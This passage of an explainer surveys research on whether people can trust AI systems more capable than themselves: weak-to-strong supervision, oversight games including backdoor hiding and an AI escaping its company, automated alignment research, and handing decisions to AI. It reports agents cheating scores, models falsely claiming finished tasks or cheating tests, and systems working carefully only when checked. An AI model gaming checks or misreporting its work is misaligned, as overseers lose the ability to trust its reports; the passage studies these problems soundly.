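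Checked answers also don't show how reliable the unchecked ones are. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, about 9%. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Anyone relying on the model's next answer without a proof would need to know how often it produces a convincing but wrong argument.

Many important claims have no precise statement to check. An engineer can ask for a proof that a program never deletes files outside its own folder, but she can't ask for a proof that it is harmless until she has defined harm. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a related point from Yudkowsky, who expects the methods used on the Riemann Hypothesis to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. If he is right, AI systems may improve fastest on questions where people least need to trust them because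 they can check the answers.

Debate can address vaguer questions, because the judge can weigh reasons instead of checking a formal proof. But the theorems then depend on the judge being right about each disputed step, which only experiments with real judges can establish. A debater can also do harm without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater that answers honestly and follows the rules may still disclose information it shouldn't.

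The verifier also has to choose the right questions, and a stronger system can help with this. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because the problems were too specific or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at the company to have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. But checking the answer to one question doesn't show whether everyone has missed a more important one. The conservationist who wants to release a moth could receive a correct proof that it will eat the invasive cactus. She would learn of the danger to native plants only if she, or someone arguing against the release, thought to ask what else the moth eats.

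## What grounds do people have for relying on AI systems more capable than they are?

People often want AI systems to give them answers that they couldn't have worked out themselves and that come without a formal proof. For example, an AI company may ask one model to assess whether the next is safe to release. Weak-to-strong trust is when a weaker judge, either a person or a machine, relies on such answers from a more capable AI system.

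To measure how well this trust works, someone has to know the right answers and count the mistakes. That is hard when the system is better than everyone available, so some researchers have replaced the person with a weak AI model and asked questions that the researchers could already answer.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Companies steer their AI systems partly by having people rate answers and training the systems to produce highly rated ones. A system much more capable than its raters might learn to repeat their mistakes, or it might learn what they were trying to reward and do it better than they could. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines which of these happens in language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

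They trained a small model on questions with correct answers and then used it to label new questions, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, is

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (copy's score − supervisor's score).

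For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the copy gets 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of text questions about ethics, common sense and other subjects, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train their chatbots, so this task most resembles real supervision.

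A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from text, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the text questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method they tried worked on every task.

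The student also learns some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. With unlimited training data, a student trained only to match the labels would match them perfectly, mistakes included, and recover nothing. Stopping training when accuracy peaked improved the recovery on text questions by 15 percentage points. But Burns and colleagues could find the peak only by checking the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

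*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. The student's errors depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and too much training makes the student copy the supervisor. Under certain assumptions, the student also improves on the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. In practice, though, disagreement isn't a reliable sign of improvement, because a student also disagrees with its supervisor when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right.

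Burns and colleagues point out other differences between their experiments and the case they care about. Their models were trained on a lot of text by people who could already do these tasks, so the relevant knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. Future systems will also have learned a great deal about how people think, and may imitate human mistakes more easily than these student models imitated the mistakes of a small model.

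### Judges across a capability gap

The supervisors in that experiment made honest mistakes, and nobody was trying to exploit them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the harder case in which the stronger system tries to defeat its overseer. They had language models play four games:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers try to identify a secret opponent through discussion and voting.
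- **Debate:** One model judges a debate between two others.
- **Backdoor Code:** One model hides a harmful change in a program, and another inspects the program for it.
- **Wargames:** One model plays an AI that wants to escape from its company, and another plays the monitor that has to stop it.

They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ratings work as in chess. A player rated g points below its opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(g/400)) chance of winning, which is one in eleven for a gap of 400 points.

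Engels and colleagues also rated each model's skill separately as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. They worked out how these ratings rise with general ability, then used the trends to estimate how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one whose general ability is rated 400 points higher.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
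| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens, and the estimate for debate approaches 50%.

These estimates assume that people use the best available number of stages. The trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and every check has to succeed. Suppose that each extra point of general ability makes a model one point better both as an overseer and as an opponent, that overseers have an 800-point advantage over equally capable opponents, and that the target is 800 points more capable than the trusted model. In a single step the two sides are evenly matched, so oversight succeeds half the time. With two stages, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in each, which gives it about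 a 91% chance of winning each stage and an 83% chance of winning both. Five stages raise the overall chance of success to about 88%, but adding more lowers it because each stage is another chance to fail.

Stages don't help if the opponent has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. A single step is then the best option, but it will probably fail. Burns and colleagues found that stages were similarly unreliable in training, where a chain of intermediate models helped considerably with chess, slightly with text questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

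On most sets of debate questions, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the Backdoor Code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector because stronger attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked, though the working ones were no harder to spot.

The rules of Mafia determine the winner, and the researchers knew the correct answers in the debates. In Wargames, however, a third language model narrated the story and judged whether the AI had escaped, so that result has no independent check. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for multiple steps. Much stronger systems have since replaced the models they used, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

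### Research with a score to improve

By 2026, AI systems could do parts of safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models. The behaviours included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief.

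Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five public tests of the behaviour. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the new model's improvement as a fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With two tests, for example, a model that closes 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A model must improve on every test to score above zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest.

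The agents knew which tests counted but never saw the questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, and they kept one test secret from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the secret test. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the behaviour, those methods reduced it in almost every case.

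For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck.

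They also tried a case closer to what concerns people who build successors. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

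This is encouraging, but the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. Chen and colleagues also reported Sonnet 5's success using the same audit score it was trying to improve. They had no separate measure of whether the new model was safer in ways the audit missed, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

A monitoring system searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of them (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others had imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a method that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a confirmed case, but the monitor may have missed some cheating.

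People could tell whether an agent's method had worked without understanding its reasoning, because they had chosen the tests beforehand and a separate program did the scoring. This evidence supports relying on such agents for problems that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it might not extend to research without clear measures, or to dangerous behaviours that nobody has written a test for.

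### Research without a score

The same model did much worse on research questions that had no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credit for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

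They rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had surveyed the literature, fixed broken machines and run hundreds of experiments with little help. But they had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

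The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. One reviewer, a separate copy of the model, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

Both papers were bad, so this result could mean either that AI systems can judge research better than they can do it or that they would reject any paper. Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers to find out which.

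A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

People's intuitions about what the agents could do were also unreliable. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The agents resolved all but one of these errors themselves.

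The reviewers could judge the work because they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary reviewers are much less consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. People who rely on a system for answers that no person has found will have no original authors to ask.

### Which research can people evaluate?

These results are relevant to whether people should hand safety research over to AI. The main argument for doing so is that safety research may fall behind if AI systems build their successors quickly while a few hundred people work on safety.

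Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that the prospects for automating this research depend on how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a measurable score, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which people judge a claim by running experiments and testing its predictions. Humanity has a good record of evaluating such work, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it.

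He worries more about conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether a collection of findings shows that a system is safe. People evaluate such research mainly by thinking and arguing. They have to use the same methods in philosophy and politics, where disagreements often last for centuries.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first. AI systems could then run many experiments on ways of evaluating the conceptual work, such as debate or tools that examine a model's internals. He notes that these systems need only match the best human researchers, so people wouldn't have to evaluate work far beyond their own level. If that succeeds, the systems could help with whatever comes next.

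People can also judge a piece of work by its source instead of its content. A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory may still trust it because professors wrote it and were probably trying to get it right. It is harder to know whether an AI system is trying to get things right. Carlsmith suggests studying how systems behave where people can check them, and trying to learn whether they will behave the same way where people can't.

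Kirgis and colleagues' experiment partly supports his view. The agents did experimental research badly, but experts could recognise the failures, and so could try to correct them. However, the agents were weakest at deciding which ideas deserved more work and what a result showed, and ordinary science depends on these judgements too.

Carlsmith finds some comfort in commercial incentives, because companies that want AI to cure diseases or design products will also have to learn how to evaluate work that is hard to score. But he warns that they may learn this too late to help safety research, and that automation would not remove the need for more time.

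Jan Leike, who worked on the 2023 experiment with weak supervisors and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is also optimistic. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he thinks models are becoming better aligned with each generation. He thinks it would be much easier to build a system that matches people at safety research, and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves, than to make a superhuman system safe directly. He concedes that researchers are still working on "easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

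Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, replies that good behaviour in limited roles is very little evidence about far more capable systems that work more independently. The 3,000 correct answers had a similar limit, since they supported trust only on questions drawn in the same way. The safety researchers Transformer asked also knew of no public test of whether a model is ready to do safety research on its own, and no agreed standard for passing one.

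### Convincing work that is wrong

Even a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone could mislead people about safety. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen if people use each generation of AI to judge whether the next is safe.

They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how much a model's honesty in a test shows about how it will behave in use. People can't settle this by giving a possibly dangerous system the power to do serious harm and watching what it does.

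Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that undermines every study. Then the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. Someone who overlooked the shared theory would be far too confident, even if the 20% figure were correct for each study.

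Research by people has the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make it worse. Copies of a model share their training, so they may make the same mistakes, and a copy checking another's work may miss them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision about which attempts involved cheating.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An AI agent might write a test of whether a model is secretly plotting and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

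If people train an AI system by rewarding research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they can't see. A logical inductor's prices have a similar weakness, but the inductor learns the truth about settled questions, while a reviewer who approves a mistaken safety argument may never find out that it was mistaken.

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The delay did little harm. But if people release a dangerous AI system because they wrongly believe it is safe, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. The theorems about logical inductors don't rule out such a mistake, since they allow any finite number of bad prices before the good ones.

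Current AI systems already sometimes report success when they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues note that, on coding tasks with no solution, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

People can catch AI systems cutting corners or pretending to have succeeded when the tasks are simple. Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, suggests that innocent mistakes may therefore be the more serious problem. Even if developers train this behaviour away, the systems might still be unable to solve the hardest safety problems, and might produce flawed solutions that look good both to people and to the systems themselves.

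Kirgis and colleagues' agents are a mild example. A review of the agents' records found no significant attempts to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. The agents' papers were still wrong about what the experiments showed. Expert reviewers noticed the errors, but they might not notice a subtler mistake on a question they had never studied.

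Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. One is to train systems on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. But checking whether it had carried over would again require people to judge the hard task. The other is to break the task into parts that people can judge, as debate does. But some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't cover how to combine conclusions whose errors are related.

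They mostly give reasons to expect hidden errors and don't measure how common these errors are, but they suggest ways to find out. Researchers could use tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, and see whether a method helps the novices reach the experts' conclusions. They could also ask one team to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another to find them with AI's help.

### Handing over decisions as well as research

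Some people expect AI systems to take over strategic decisions too. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing strategy. Humans would keep control over long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the world.

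He sets several conditions. The systems must not secretly work against the people who rely on them. They must try to do what those people want on long, vague tasks whose results nobody can check, and be capable enough to succeed. They also need what he calls wisdom, which includes forming sensible beliefs on subjects where they get little or no feedback.

Each condition is hard to confirm, most clearly the last. A good forecasting record shows that a system forms sensible beliefs on subjects where it gets feedback, but it is much weaker evidence about the system's beliefs on other subjects.

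Greenblatt hopes that the first systems won't need to be perfect, only good enough to make their successors more trustworthy as well as more capable, and that those successors will do the same. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". This is a stronger condition than tiling, which requires only that an agent have no motive to change its design. Greenblatt feels fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it would be to reach.

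He recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, probably no more capable than the best human experts. People can oversee such systems more easily, and he thinks the systems are less likely to be deceptive. These systems could then decide whether anyone should build something stronger. Engels and colleagues' estimates give some support to keeping the capability gap small, but they don't address whether a system can judge its own successors.

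Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks successfully at more than 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. This estimate leaves out the chance of failing to make a good start, which people would have to judge for themselves. He considers a rushed handover extremely risky and would much prefer more time, but he told Transformer that "if progress speeds up", there are no better options.

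Greenblatt describes a partial handover, in which people rely on AI for some tasks and keep others, such as strategy, until they have better reasons to hand those over too. Similarly, an inductor can follow a stronger system only on questions about prime numbers, where that system has a good record. Partial reliance lets people match their trust to the evidence, at least until human work becomes too slow to be useful.

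The system may also be able to tell which tasks people check, and it could work carefully only when it expects a check. Its record on checked work would then be weak evidence about its unchecked work. Because of this concern, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made the larger models and the early version of Opus 4.8 more likely to recognise a test.

Random checks can help. Suppose a system does 10,000 pieces of work, and experts then examine 300 chosen at random, so the system couldn't have predicted which ones they would check. If the experts find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 10,000 contain a mistake they would have recognised. But they have to be able to judge any piece that is drawn. If some of the work is beyond them, they must exclude it from the draw or approve it without properly checking it, and a capable system may be able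 to predict which work that is.
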